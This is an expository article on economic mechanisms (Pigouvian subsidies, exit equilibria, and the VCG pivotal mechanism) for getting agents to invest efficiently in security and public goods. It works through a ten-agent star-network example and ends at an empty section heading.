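# Payment schemes that correct externalities in public-good and security investment, and when every agent will agree to join them

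## Investments that protect others, and what a payment scheme must achieve

An externality is an effect that one agent's choice has on others and that no price reflects. Spending on security often has such effects. A firm that removes malware from its machines lowers its own risk and that of every firm it exchanges files with, but those firms pay it nothing. The firm therefore weighs the full cost of the work against only part of the benefit, and does less than would be best for the group. Much the same is true of flood defences, vaccination and most other public goods.

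Payments between the agents can correct this if those who gain from an agent's investment pay the investor. Economists have designed several such schemes, and some lead every agent to invest the right amount once all of them have joined. But an agent that is free to refuse will join only if it does at least as well inside the scheme as outside, where it may still enjoy the protection that members pay for. Whether a scheme can get every agent to join without outside money depends on who protects whom, what the agents know about each other, and what happens to an agent that stays out.

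### Why security is partly a public good

A benefit is non-excludable when nobody can withhold it from those who do not pay. Early examples collected in Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* include a well-placed lighthouse, which guides ships that pay no toll, and a lamp at the door of a private house, which also lights the street. Computer security is often like the lamp. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) describes malware that spreads through its victim's address book. A user who installs a protective tool also shields the people in that address book, and because their risk has fallen, the tool is slightly less worth buying for them. This leads to free riding, since each agent's protection gives its neighbours a reason to spend less on their own.

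Some security spending benefits only the spender. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang distinguish protection, such as a firewall, from self-insurance, such as keeping back-ups. Back-ups reduce only the owner's loss after an attack, so the owner has every reason to buy the right amount. Protection can even harm others. If an attacker always targets the least protected machine, one user's extra effort diverts the attacker to another user. They found that for almost all parameter values, users in this situation spend more than is best for the group. The standard model excludes such cases by assuming that one agent's investment never raises another's risk.

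Non-excludability makes participation hard to achieve, because an agent that leaves a security scheme still benefits from its neighbours' improved security. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, contrast security with transmission power in a communication network, which the operator can deny to a user who will not pay.

### The investment model

There are N agents. Agent i chooses an investment x_i of zero or more, and x stands for the whole list of investments. Agent i's cost is

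g_i(x) = f_i(x) + h_i(x_i)

where f_i is its expected loss from attacks and h_i is what it spends on its own investment. Naghizadeh and Liu assume that f_i never rises when any agent invests more, and that it is convex, so each further unit of investment prevents less than the one before. Spending h_i rises with x_i and is convex as well: security gets dearer, or at least no cheaper, as an agent buys more of it. If agent i also pays a transfer t_i, its full bill is g_i(x) + t_i. A positive t_i is a tax on the agent and a negative t_i is a payment to it.

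Because payments are assumed to add directly to an agent's costs, a transfer costs the payer exactly what it gives the receiver, and the group's total cost does not depend on who pays whom. If one list of investments has a lower total cost than another, some set of balanced transfers therefore makes every agent better off under it, which justifies comparing lists by total cost. The assumption ignores income effects, in which the same payment may hurt a poor agent more than a rich one. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, regards these effects as a secondary concern for computer systems, but they are harder to dismiss when the agents are countries of very different wealth.

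In the unregulated equilibrium, there is no payment scheme, and each agent picks the investment x_i that minimises its own cost g_i, given what the others invest. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can lower its cost by changing only its own investment. The social optimum, x*, is the list of investments that minimises the sum of all the g_i.

### The gap at the margin, and the payment that closes it

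Take an agent that invests a positive amount. On its own, it stops at the point where one more unit would cost as much as it saves the agent itself:

h_i′(x_i) = −∂f_i/∂x_i

The optimum requires the agent to carry on until one more unit would cost as much as it saves everybody:

h_i′(x_i) = −∂f_i/∂x_i − Σ_{j≠i} ∂f_j/∂x_i

The two conditions differ by the final sum, which, including its minus sign, is zero or positive because investment never raises anyone's risk. This term is the marginal external benefit, the reduction in the other agents' expected losses from one more unit of x_i. The agent does not take this benefit into account when choosing x_i.

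Pigou's version of this comparison sets the marginal private net product of an investment against its marginal social net product. Ordinary contracts do not bring the two together, he argued, because the benefit falls on people who are not parties to the contract. His remedy was for the state to step in with "bounties and taxes". In the notation above, the bounty is a subsidy per unit of investment,

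s_i = −Σ_{j≠i} ∂f_j/∂x_i, with the derivatives taken at x*,

and the agent's transfer is t_i = −s_i x_i plus a constant. With this subsidy the agent's own condition becomes h_i′(x_i) = −∂f_i/∂x_i + s_i, which x* satisfies. The constant has no effect on how much the agent invests. It has a great deal to do with whether the agent wants to be in the scheme at all, and most of the design work on participation comes down to choosing it.

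Someone also has to calculate s_i, which requires knowing the risk functions of all the other agents, evaluated at an optimum that nobody has yet observed. La says that measuring these external effects correctly is a key difficulty in putting the idea into practice.

### How separate efforts combine

Whether there is a gap, and how large it is, depends on how the agents' efforts combine to produce protection. Varian, building on work by Jack Hirshleifer, distinguishes three cases and illustrates them with a city's defences. Under total effort, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when many builders strengthen one wall. Under weakest link, it depends on the lowest point of the wall. Under best shot, the city has several walls and only the highest counts. Grossklags and colleagues give network examples of the last two cases. One weak password can open a whole organisation to an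 attacker (weakest link), while a censored document stays available as long as a single machine serves it (best shot).

Suppose agent i values a working system at v_i and pays c_i per unit of effort. When reliability depends on total effort, the agent with the highest ratio v_i/c_i does all the work in equilibrium. Adding more identical agents leaves total effort unchanged, but the optimal total rises with every agent who benefits, so the shortfall grows with the group. The equilibrium can also assign the work to the wrong agent, because the agent with the highest ratio may be the one who values the system most, even if another has a lower cost of effort. The outcome is similar in the best-shot case, where reliability depends only on the highest individual effort. One agent contributes and the others free ride.

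In the weakest-link case, no agent gains by exceeding the lowest effort of the others, so there is a range of equilibria, from no effort up to the level that suits the agent with the lowest benefit-cost ratio. If the agents are identical, the best of these equilibria is the social optimum, so they need to coordinate, but no payment is needed to make the optimal effort worthwhile. The best equilibrium falls short of the optimum only when the agents differ and the least motivated one limits the effort of the rest.

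The form of the payment matters too. Varian shows that, with total effort and two agents, a fine can achieve the same result as Pigou's bounty. If agent 1, which has the lower cost of effort, must pay v_2 whenever the system fails, its stake in a working system becomes v_1 + v_2, the stake of the whole group. The fine can go to agent 2 as compensation. This removes agent 2's reason to make any effort, but at the optimum it should make none anyway. With weakest link, the same compensation would fail because the system needs effort from both agents. For that case Varian uses a negligence rule, under which an agent pays for a failure only if its own effort fell below a standard set by a court.

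*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models two airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens removes the risk from bags checked in with it, but it has no time to screen bags transferred from the other airline. Let c be the cost of screening, L the loss if a plane blows up, p the probability that an unscreened bag destroys the airline's own plane, and q the probability that it destroys the other airline's. An airline loses L whether it suffers one disaster or several. In the paper's numerical example, p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1000 and c = 185. If the other airline screens, screening costs 185 and saves pL = 200, so it is worthwhile. If the other airline does not screen, screening saves only pL(1 − q) = 180, because a transferred bag may destroy the plane anyway, so it is not worthwhile. It is therefore an equilibrium for both airlines to screen, at a cost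 of 185 each, and also for neither to screen, at an expected cost of 280 each.

Here one agent's investment strengthens the other's reason to invest, the reverse of La's address book example, so a small payment to one agent can lead both to invest. An airline that screens alone has an expected cost of 285, compared with 280 if neither airline screens. A subsidy of slightly more than 5 to one airline makes screening its better choice whatever the other does, and the other then screens without a subsidy.

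### A star with ten agents

Naghizadeh and Liu use a star-shaped network that is simple enough to solve by hand. One agent, the root, is connected to all the others, the leaves, which have no links among themselves. One might picture a software supplier and its customers. The root's investment protects everybody. A leaf's investment protects only itself and the root. Take nine leaves, a risk function exp(−z) and a cost of 0.1 per unit of investment:

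root: g_1 = exp(−(x_1 + x_2 + … + x_10)) + 0.1 x_1

leaf j: g_j = exp(−(x_1 + x_j)) + 0.1 x_j

If nobody invests, each agent's expected loss is 1 and the total is 10.

In one equilibrium, only the root invests. It invests until its marginal saving, exp(−x_1), falls to the unit cost of 0.1, so x_1 = ln 10 = 2.303. A leaf's marginal saving then starts at exactly 0.1 and falls with its own investment, so no leaf invests. Each of the ten agents has an expected loss of 0.1, and the root spends 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230, for a total cost of 1.230.

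There is another equilibrium, in which only the leaves invest. With x_1 = 0, each leaf chooses ln 10 for itself. The root benefits from all nine investments, which total about 20.7 and reduce its risk to one in a billion, so it has no reason to invest. Each leaf bears 0.1 + 0.230 = 0.330, and the total is 2.972. No equilibrium has both the root and the leaves investing, because each leaf would top up the root's investment to 2.303, and the root, already protected well beyond that level, would cut back. More generally, Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, proved that every network has an equilibrium in which some agents contribute and the rest free ride. For best-shot games, the lecture notes *Games on Networks* (2013) show that the possible groups of contributors are sets of agents with no links to each other, to which nobody can be added without creating a link. In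 a star, these are the centre alone or all the outer agents together.

At the social optimum only the root invests, because moving a unit of investment from a leaf to the root doesn't change total spending or the protection of those two agents, and it improves everyone else's protection. The optimal x_1 therefore minimises 10 exp(−x_1) + 0.1 x_1. Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(−x_1) = 0.01, so x_1 = ln 100 = 4.605. Expected losses add up to 0.1 and the root spends 0.461, so the total cost is 0.561.

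| Outcome | Root invests | Each leaf invests | Root's cost | Each leaf's cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, root only | 2.303 | 0 | 0.330 | 0.100 | 1.230 |
| Equilibrium, leaves only | 0 | 2.303 | 0.000 | 0.330 | 2.972 |
| Social optimum | 4.605 | 0 | 0.471 | 0.010 | 0.561 |

At the optimum, one more unit of investment by the root saves each of the nine leaves 0.01, so Pigou's subsidy to the root is s_1 = 0.09 per unit. This lowers the root's net price per unit from 0.1 to 0.01, and at that price it chooses to invest 4.605. A leaf's investment helps only the root, so its subsidy is 0.01 per unit, which is too little to make it invest.

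But the subsidy does not eliminate the bad equilibrium. If the leaves expect the root to invest nothing, each invests 2.408 at its net price of 0.09. The root is then almost perfectly safe again, so it invests nothing even at a net price of 0.01. The root's subsidy of 0.09 per unit is correct near the optimum but far too low here, where its first unit would save the leaves a total of 0.81. Because a flat rate is correct at only one point, a scheme that must work from any starting point needs payments that change with the others' losses.

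### Four demands on a scheme

The most obvious demand is efficient investment: in the star, 4.605 from the root and nothing from the leaves.

The scheme must also reach that result through the agents' own choices. A designer who does not know the risk functions must ask the agents about them, and a leaf whose tax rises with its stated benefit has a reason to understate it. Some schemes make honest reporting the best choice for each agent whatever the others report. Others guarantee only that the investments will be correct when every agent's message is a best reply to the others' messages.

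The agents must also be willing to take part. Moving from the root-only equilibrium to the optimum raises the root's own cost by 0.14, so it would refuse without payment. The leaves gain 0.09 each, or 0.81 together, which is more than enough to cover the root's increase. But a leaf that declines to pay is still connected to the root, so it may lose much less than 0.09 by declining.

Finally, the scheme should run no deficit, meaning that the transfers must sum to zero or more. The subsidy to the root is 0.09 × 4.605 = 0.414. Pigou had in mind a state, which can pay this subsidy out of general taxation. A group of firms without tax revenue has to raise the 0.414 from the leaves, the agents with the most to gain from staying out. Naghizadeh and Liu proved that no scheme of taxes and payments can guarantee efficiency, willing participation and a budget without a deficit together in every security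 game.

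## What an agent compares joining with

In the star, a leaf's cost is 0.100 in the root-only equilibrium and only 0.010 once the root invests optimally. Suppose a scheme taxes each leaf 0.05. If one refusal would return everyone to the root-only equilibrium, a leaf will agree to pay, because its total cost with the tax is 0.060 rather than 0.100. If the other nine agents would carry on without it, the leaf can keep almost all of the root's protection without paying the tax, so it does better to refuse. An agent's willingness to join therefore depends on what it expects to happen if it stays out, and the standard definitions make different assumptions about this.

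### Two definitions of willingness

A scheme satisfies individual rationality if every agent does at least as well inside it as in the unregulated equilibrium. Writing x̄ for the investments in that equilibrium, the condition for agent i is

g_i(x*) + t_i ≤ g_i(x̄)

Voluntary participation requires instead that every agent does at least as well as it would by leaving alone while all the others stay in:

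g_i(x*) + t_i ≤ g_i(x̂^i)

Here x̂^i is the list of investments that results when agent i leaves. Both conditions assume that agents know each other's costs. When costs are private information, an agent's willingness to join also depends on whether it decides before learning its own costs (ex ante participation) or after (interim participation).

Naghizadeh and Liu point out that the two conditions are equivalent for an excludable good such as transmission power. A user who refuses to pay gets no power, just as it had none before the scheme, so the right-hand sides of the two conditions are equal. They can differ for security. If the scheme has raised its members' investments, an agent may be much better off outside the scheme than before it existed, and will then pay much less to join.

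With private goods, individual rationality follows from the freedom to refuse, because a trader who turns down a bargain keeps what it had. Healy notes in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Goods Allocations* that this reasoning fails for public goods, because an agent that refuses may still consume what the others produce. Healy cites Green and Laffont, who instead base the condition on an ethical belief that each agent has a right to its initial endowment and to the welfare it could get from it. On this reading, individual rationality limits what a government may impose but does not predict who will sign up.

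The literature does not use the terms consistently. Naghizadeh and Liu call the comparison with staying out "individual rationality" in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) and "voluntary participation" in their 2015 paper. A theorem that a mechanism is individually rational is therefore hard to interpret without checking which baseline it uses.

### The exit equilibrium

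To apply the second condition, one has to predict what every agent does after one of them leaves. The 2013 paper calls the agent that refuses to join a "loner". The loner chooses the best investment for itself given the members' investments, and the members may then revise theirs. The 2015 paper uses the term "exit equilibrium" for the point where this adjustment stops. At that point, the loner minimises its own cost given the members' investments, and the members minimise the sum of their costs given the loner's investment.

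The members respond to an agent that leaves only by ignoring its losses when they decide how much to invest. Suppose one leaf of the star drops out. The root and the eight remaining leaves now minimise 9 exp(−x_1) + 0.1 x_1, so the root invests ln 90 = 4.500, slightly less than the 4.605 it would invest with everyone in. The departed leaf's expected loss rises from 0.0100 to 0.0111. A unit of its own investment would cost 0.1 and save it far less, so it invests nothing and ends up 0.0011 worse off than if it had stayed.

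If the root opts out, the remaining members are nine leaves that do not protect each other, so acting as a group does not change their choices. One exit equilibrium is therefore the root-only equilibrium from before the scheme, where the root's cost is 0.330.

### Adding up what the agents will pay

Suppose that the designer knows every cost function and that joining means signing a contract that fixes both the agent's investment and its tax. Rearranging the participation condition gives the highest tax that agent i will accept, its cap:

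t_i ≤ g_i(x̂^i) − g_i(x*)

A negative cap means that the agent joins only if it receives at least that much. For the scheme to run no deficit, the taxes must sum to zero or more, which is possible only if the caps do. An efficient scheme that every agent will join, and that needs no outside money, therefore exists only if

Σ g_i(x̂^i) ≥ Σ g_i(x*)

The agents' exit costs must add up to at least the total cost at the optimum. With full information and enforceable contracts, this condition is also sufficient, because the designer can charge every agent its cap, or reduce the taxes until they sum to zero.

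The test for individual rationality has the same form, with g_i(x̄) in place of g_i(x̂^i). In the star, the two tests give opposite answers:

| | Cost at optimum | Unregulated cost | Cap against unregulated equilibrium | Exit cost | Cap against exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0.471 | 0.330 | −0.140 | 0.330 | −0.140 |
| Each leaf | 0.0100 | 0.1000 | +0.0900 | 0.0111 | +0.0011 |
| All ten agents | 0.561 | 1.230 | +0.670 | 0.430 | −0.130 |

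If agents compare joining with the unregulated equilibrium, the leaves' combined gain of 0.81 easily covers the 0.140 that the root needs. If they compare joining with exit, the root still needs 0.140, but the leaves will pay at most 0.010 in total. Someone outside the group would have to supply the remaining 0.130.

The first test can never fail, in the star or in any other game of this kind, because the unregulated costs all come from one list of investments, x̄, and by definition no list has a lower total cost than x*. The exit costs come from ten different situations, in each of which a single agent leaves and takes advantage of the nine that remain. No one list of investments gives all ten agents their exit costs at once, so the sum of those costs can fall below the lowest total the group could achieve. In the star, the exit costs sum to 0.430, while the lowest achievable total is 0.561.

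The gap between the tests widens as the star grows. With N agents, three or more, and a unit cost of c below 1, the caps against the unregulated equilibrium sum to c(N − 1 − ln N), while the caps against exit sum to c(1 − ln N). The group gains more from the optimum as N grows, but the deficit also rises because each leaf's cap against exit is only c/(N(N − 1)). When one of many leaves exits, the remaining members hardly change what they do, so that leaf loses almost nothing.

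A group might try to make the easier test apply by agreeing that a single refusal ends the scheme. A leaf that refused would then face the unregulated equilibrium, which it would pay up to 0.090 to avoid. But if a leaf did refuse, the other nine's costs would come to 1.130 if they disbanded as agreed and 0.550 if they carried on together, so the leaf has good reason to doubt that they would disband.

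The theory of climate treaties contains a similar pair of assumptions. A treaty is internally stable if no member gains by leaving while the rest stay together. It is in the gamma-core if no group of countries gains by breaking away when those left behind then act separately. Tulkens (2014) argues that the two notions are compatible and that the first complements the second.

### When there are several exit equilibria

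A departure can lead to more than one equilibrium. The exit equilibrium above is the only one when a leaf leaves the star, but when the root leaves there is also a second, identical to the leaves-only equilibrium, in which the root bears almost no cost. If the root expected that second equilibrium, it would join only if paid at least 0.471, its entire cost at the optimum, and the caps would sum to −0.461.

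The leaves prefer the first outcome, which costs them 0.100 each instead of 0.330, and the root prefers the second. If the leaves could commit to investing nothing before the root decided, the root would have to protect itself, but the definition of an exit equilibrium does not specify who can commit first. Naghizadeh and Liu work through only the outcome in which the departed root keeps investing. This does not weaken their result for the star, because the caps already sum to a negative number in that outcome and the other outcome makes the deficit larger. In other games, including some in which all the agents' efforts add together, whether a scheme can work depends on which exit equilibrium is chosen.

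The choice of equilibrium also affects the individual rationality test, but only the size of the result. If the leaves did all the investing before the scheme, the caps against the unregulated equilibrium sum to 2.412. In that case, voluntary participation is not the stricter condition for every agent. The root bore almost nothing before the scheme, so the scheme must give it 0.471 to satisfy individual rationality. It needs only 0.140 to satisfy voluntary participation if it expects to invest alone after leaving.

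### Treating outsiders as absent

Many proofs that an efficient, balanced scheme is individually rational use an even easier baseline. In *Local public good provisioning in networks*, Sharma and Teneketzis (2012) study networks in which each user's action affects only some of the other users. Their mechanism, in which users exchange proposals about actions and prices, reaches the optimum with taxes that sum to zero. Each user learns the rules and then decides whether to take part. Users who decline count as "out of the system", and the mechanism runs on the network without their nodes. Individual rationality means that each participant does at least as well as it would out of the system.

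The theorem compares the outcome with an "initial allocation", in which the user pays no tax and every action that affects it, including its own, is zero. This makes sense for the paper's main application, a base station that divides its transmission power among mobile phones. The base station carries out all the actions, so it can leave a user with no signal. The assumption fits another of the paper's examples less well. When one town cuts its pollution, the air also improves in nearby towns, including any that decline to join the scheme.

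Naghizadeh and Liu make this objection to the whole family of mechanisms from which they adapted their own. The usual proof assumes that outsiders get none of the good, but an agent outside a security scheme still benefits from the members' spillovers, chooses its own investment and pays no tax. In the star, the baseline of zero actions gives each agent a cost of 1, and the caps sum to 9.439. Even an agent with no neighbours could reduce its cost to 0.330 by investing 2.303 in its own protection. Because joining only has to beat the high baseline cost, the individual rationality that Sharma and Teneketzis prove is a weaker participation condition, and they can prove it together with efficiency and a balanced budget without contradicting the impossibility result for security games.

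### Withholding a payment

Healy studies participation in a different setting, where agents pay a central producer to make a public good. A mechanism proposes an amount of the good and a payment from each agent. Each agent then either pays in full or pays nothing, and output falls to whatever the remaining payments can buy. The proposal satisfies equilibrium participation if every agent prefers to pay when all the others do.

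In Healy's example, two agents have 50 units of money each and the public good costs 10 per unit. If y is the amount produced, agent 1 values it at 21y − 2y² and agent 2 at 77y − 9y². An agent's payoff is this value plus the money it has left, so here a higher number is better. The efficient amount is 4 units, which cost 40, and at that point one more unit is worth 5 to each agent. Prices that match marginal benefits would therefore split the bill equally. The table compares this with an unequal split:

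| Payments requested (agent 1, agent 2) | Agent 1 pays | Agent 1 withholds | Agent 2 pays | Agent 2 withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 82 | 84 | 194 | 168 |
| 30, 10 | 72 | 69 | 204 | 200 |

Under the equal split, agent 1 withholds its payment of 20 because paying would raise output from 2 units to 4, and those two units are worth only 18 to it. It would pay if charged 30, because that payment raises output from 1 unit to 4, and the three units are worth 33 to it. The gain is larger because earlier units are more valuable. In the exit-equilibrium test, an agent's cap is a fixed number, so raising its tax can only make it less willing to join. Here, a larger charge also reduces the output that remains if the agent withholds, which can make it more willing to pay.

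This effect relies on two assumptions. One is that the agent must pay all or nothing. Healy's *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies* (2007) places that rule between full enforcement, where the proposal takes effect, and no enforcement, where each agent chooses how much to give. If agent 2 paid 10 and agent 1 could choose its own amount, agent 1 would pay 17.5 instead of 30.

The other assumption is that the remaining agents keep their payments unchanged after a refusal. Suppose instead that agent 2 could choose again once agent 1 had refused. Agent 2 values the good highly enough to buy 3.72 units on its own, so agent 1 would get a payoff of 100.5 without paying, compared with 69 when agent 2's payment stays at 10. If agent 1 compared joining with this exit equilibrium, it would accept a charge of at most 1.5. Healy's version suits a fund that collects fixed pledges and then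 spends what it receives. The exit equilibrium better describes firms that can adjust their security spending after one of them drops out.

Equilibrium participation is stricter than individual rationality, which Healy measures against a starting point with no public good. An agent that withholds its payment keeps all its money and may still enjoy some of the good, so it is at least as well off as at that starting point. Charging the reluctant agents more does not always work. Suppose that n agents each value the first unit of a good at 3/(2n) and that the unit costs 1. Together they value it at 1.5, so they should buy it. But an agent that withholds a payment of t saves t and loses only 3t/(2n), which is less than t for any group of two or more. With ten agents, an agent that withholds 0.10 loses 0.015 in value. No division of the bill gets everyone to pay, so only a proposal to produce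 nothing satisfies equilibrium participation.

Healy also proves that as an economy grows, the proposals that satisfy equilibrium participation shrink towards producing nothing, and concludes that large groups need some power to coerce. The proof enlarges the economy by splitting the same total wealth among more and more copies of each agent. Each copy's payment then has a vanishing effect on output but remains a noticeable share of its wealth, so the copy eventually withholds it. The theorem no longer holds if each newcomer instead brings its own full wealth, because an agent that values the good enough to pay for it alone will still do so, however many others join the economy and pay nothing.

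## Paying each agent its effect on the others: the pivotal mechanism

To charge each agent its cap, the designer must know every agent's cost function. If the designer has to ask agents for these functions, the transfers must not reward false answers. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves independently found a family of transfers under which each agent does best by answering honestly. William Vickrey had used the same idea for auctions in 1961, so economists call these schemes Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms.

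### Why honest reports are best

Each agent i reports a cost function ĝ_i, which may or may not be its true one, g_i. The designer then picks the investments x that minimise the sum of the reported costs, and the agents are under contract to carry them out. Finally, agent i pays

t_i = Σ_{j≠i} ĝ_j(x) − k_i

The first part is the total cost that the other agents report for the chosen investments. The second part, k_i, can be any amount that depends only on the other agents' reports.

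Adding this transfer to agent i's true cost gives its full bill:

g_i(x) + t_i = [g_i(x) + Σ_{j≠i} ĝ_j(x)] − k_i

Agent i cannot change k_i or the functions ĝ_j. Its report affects its bill only through the designer's choice of x, so it wants the x that makes the bracket as small as possible. If it reports g_i truthfully, the designer minimises exactly this bracket, so no other report can give it a lower bill. This holds whether or not the other reports are true, so honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do.

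The choice of k_i doesn't affect whether agents report honestly, but it determines whether they will join. Suppose the designer of a scheme for the star sets every k_i to zero. Each agent then bears its own cost plus everyone else's, a total of 0.561. The root would bear only 0.330 if it left, and a leaf only 0.011, so all ten agents would refuse to join. For a public project, where agents report benefits instead of costs, setting every k_i to zero pays them too much instead of charging them too much. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, study a version in which each agent receives the sum of the others' net benefits whenever the project goes ahead. With N agents, the subsidies add up to N − 1 times the project's total net benefit. Their remedy was to question only a random sample, and they found that the best sample size grows no faster than the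 cube root of the population.

The pivotal mechanism uses Clarke's choice of k_i, which is the lowest total cost that the other agents could reach without agent i. Agent i's transfer is then the others' cost when it is present minus their cost when it is absent. Each agent therefore pays for the harm it does to the others, or receives the value of the help it gives them.

### A yes-or-no project, and where the surplus comes from

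Suppose three firms are considering a shared monitoring service that costs 9, which they would split equally. The service is worth nothing to firm 1 and 4 each to firms 2 and 3, so their net values after paying 3 each are −3, +1 and +1. *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979) uses these net values in an example. They sum to −1, so the firms should not buy the service.

Without firm 1's report, the other two net values would sum to +2 and the purchase would go ahead. Firm 1 is pivotal because its report changes the decision. This change costs the others 2, so firm 1 pays a tax of 2. Without firm 2's report, the remaining values would sum to −2 and the decision would be the same, so firm 2 pays nothing. The same goes for firm 3. The scheme collects 2 and pays out nothing.

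In a project like this one, every pivotal tax is zero or positive, so no agent ever receives a payment. Whether or not agent i reports, the others face the same two options, to buy or not to buy, at the same cost shares. The decision made without agent i is the one that suits them best, so agent i's report can only leave it unchanged or change it to one they like less. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, obtains the corresponding result for a good that comes in variable amounts, which is that total contributions always equal or exceed the cost of supply.

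He also argues that the excess shrinks quickly as the group grows. Under simplifying assumptions about demand, if each agent's marginal price differs by a tenth from the price assigned to it beforehand, the excess with eleven agents is 0.05% of the cost of supply.

The surplus must either leave the group or return to it in a way that doesn't depend on the reports. If firms 2 and 3 shared firm 1's tax equally, firm 2 could gain by claiming a net value of 1.5 instead of 1. The firms would still reject the service, but firm 1's tax would rise to 2.5 and firm 2 would receive 1.25 instead of 1. Clarke suggests that the government refund the expected surplus before anyone reports.

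Participation seems easy to secure in Clarke's system only because a person who reports nothing still pays the assigned share of the cost. If firm 1 stayed silent, the others would buy the service and firm 1 would owe 3 for something it does not want, so it prefers to report and pay 2. Nobody then buys the service, but firm 1 is still 2 worse off than it would be with no scheme. Fryxell objects to such payments in *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem* and proposes, as a minimum standard, that nobody should pay when nothing is produced.

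Honesty is also a dominant strategy only for agents acting alone. If firms 2 and 3 agree to claim +3 each, the total becomes +3 and the purchase goes ahead. Neither is pivotal, because removing either firm's claim leaves a total of zero, which still counts as approval. Each therefore gains 1 and pays no tax. The agreement is risky, because if firm 1's net value had been −5, each would have owed a tax of 2 for a service worth only 1 to it. Green and Laffont show that in a large population with normally distributed values, small coalitions are unlikely to gain much per member from such agreements.

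When an agent can walk away from its share of the cost, the surplus can turn into a deficit. *Public Goods, Social Alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG Relationship* (Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2025) gives an example in which an author can write a paper at a cost of 4, and two readers value it at 3 and 2. Neither reader is assigned a share of the cost. Without the first reader, the paper would not be worth writing. With that reader, the second reader gains 2 and the author bears the cost of 4, so the first reader pays their combined loss of 2. By the same reasoning, the second reader pays 1. The payments total 3, which is 1 short of the cost.

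The deficit grows if the author's cost is also private information, because the author then needs a reason to report it honestly. The paper is worth 5 to its readers, who would get nothing without the author, so the author receives 5 and the deficit is 2. In a security game, an agent whose investment protects the others is in much the same position as the author.

### The pivotal tax in a security game

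When agent i drops out of a security scheme, the others lose control over its investment, which they cannot replace exactly with their own. An agent whose investment protects many others therefore usually lowers their costs by taking part, which makes its pivotal tax negative. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, describe it as well known that the standard Clarke mechanism runs no deficit and satisfies participation constraints. In security games, the mechanism still satisfies participation constraints but may run a deficit.

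Naghizadeh and Liu adapt the tax by using the exit equilibrium as the comparison point:

t_i = Σ_{j≠i} g_j(x*) − Σ_{j≠i} g_j(x̂^i)

The first sum is the others' cost at the social optimum, and the second is their cost once agent i has left.

To check voluntary participation, write G(x) for the total cost of all N agents at investments x. Agent i's bill inside the scheme is

g_i(x*) + t_i = G(x*) − Σ_{j≠i} g_j(x̂^i)

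Outside the scheme its cost is g_i(x̂^i). It is willing to join if the first amount is no larger than the second, which rearranges to

G(x*) ≤ G(x̂^i)

This always holds, because x* has the lowest total cost of any list of investments. The rearrangement also gives the agent's gain from joining, G(x̂^i) − G(x*), which is the full amount by which its participation reduces the group's total cost, including the agent's own cost.

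The same taxes give each agent an incentive to invest the right amount, even without a contract that fixes its investment. If the first sum in the tax depends on the agents' actual investments and the second stays fixed at its exit value, agent i's cost including the tax is G(x) minus a constant. Agent i therefore does best by choosing the investment that minimises the group's total cost, given the others' investments.

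The pivotal tax removes the bad equilibrium that remained under Pigou's flat subsidy in the star. If each leaf invests 2.303 and the root invests nothing, investment by the root initially costs 0.1 per unit and saves the leaves a total of 0.9 per unit. The root receives the full saving under the tax, so it starts to invest. More generally, if total cost is smooth and convex, any set of investments that no single agent can improve by changing its own is socially optimal.

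### What the star's agents pay and receive

At the optimum, each of the nine leaves has a cost of 0.01, for a total of 0.09. If the root opts out and still invests 2.303 for its own benefit, each leaf's cost is 0.10, for a total of 0.90. The root's pivotal tax is therefore 0.09 − 0.90 = −0.81, which means the root receives 0.81.

A leaf's presence leads the group to raise the root's investment from 4.500 to 4.605, which costs 0.0105. The extra protection saves the root and the other eight leaves a total of 0.0100. The leaf pays the net burden on the others, about 0.0005.

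| | Others' cost at optimum | Others' cost after exit | Pivotal tax | Highest tax the agent would accept | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0.0900 | 0.9000 | −0.8100 | −0.1403 | 0.6697 |
| Each leaf | 0.5505 | 0.5500 | +0.0005 | +0.0011 | 0.0006 |
| All ten agents | | | −0.805 | −0.130 | 0.675 |

The nine leaves together pay less than 0.005 towards the root's 0.81, so the scheme has a deficit of 0.805. Any efficient scheme that all ten agents will join needs at least 0.130 from outside, and the pivotal mechanism needs about six times as much. Almost all of the difference goes to the root, which would join for 0.140 but receives a payment equal to the whole benefit its participation brings to the leaves. This payment exceeds the root's own cost of 0.471, leaving it a net income of 0.339.

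The part of each agent's transfer that does not depend on its own behaviour is a participation charge. With full information, the designer could raise the root's charge by 0.670 without changing how much the root wants to invest. Raising each leaf's charge by 0.0006 as well would reduce the deficit to 0.130, and each agent would then be indifferent between joining and leaving.

The generous payment has a justification when costs are private, because the designer cannot tell the highest charge an agent will accept. Delacrétaz and colleagues note that in their setting, where an agent who stays out gets a fixed payoff of zero, VCG's deficit is at least as small as that of any other efficient mechanism that agents join willingly and in which honest reporting is a dominant strategy.

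The gap between the pivotal deficit and the smallest possible deficit widens as the star grows. With N agents and a unit cost of c, the root receives c(N − 1)²/N, which grows roughly in proportion to N. The smallest possible deficit is c(ln N − 1), which grows far more slowly. For a hundred agents and c = 0.1, the pivotal deficit is 9.80, while a deficit of 0.36 would be enough to keep everyone in. The root's benefit to the leaves grows with every leaf, but the compensation it needs depends only on how much more it has to invest.

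All these figures are for the exit equilibrium in which the root keeps investing after exiting. In the other exit equilibrium, only the leaves invest, and their total cost is 2.972. The root's payment is then 2.882, more than five times the group's total cost at the optimum. In some security games where efforts add together, however, the pivotal taxes do cover the payments.

### When the comparison depends on the agent's own report

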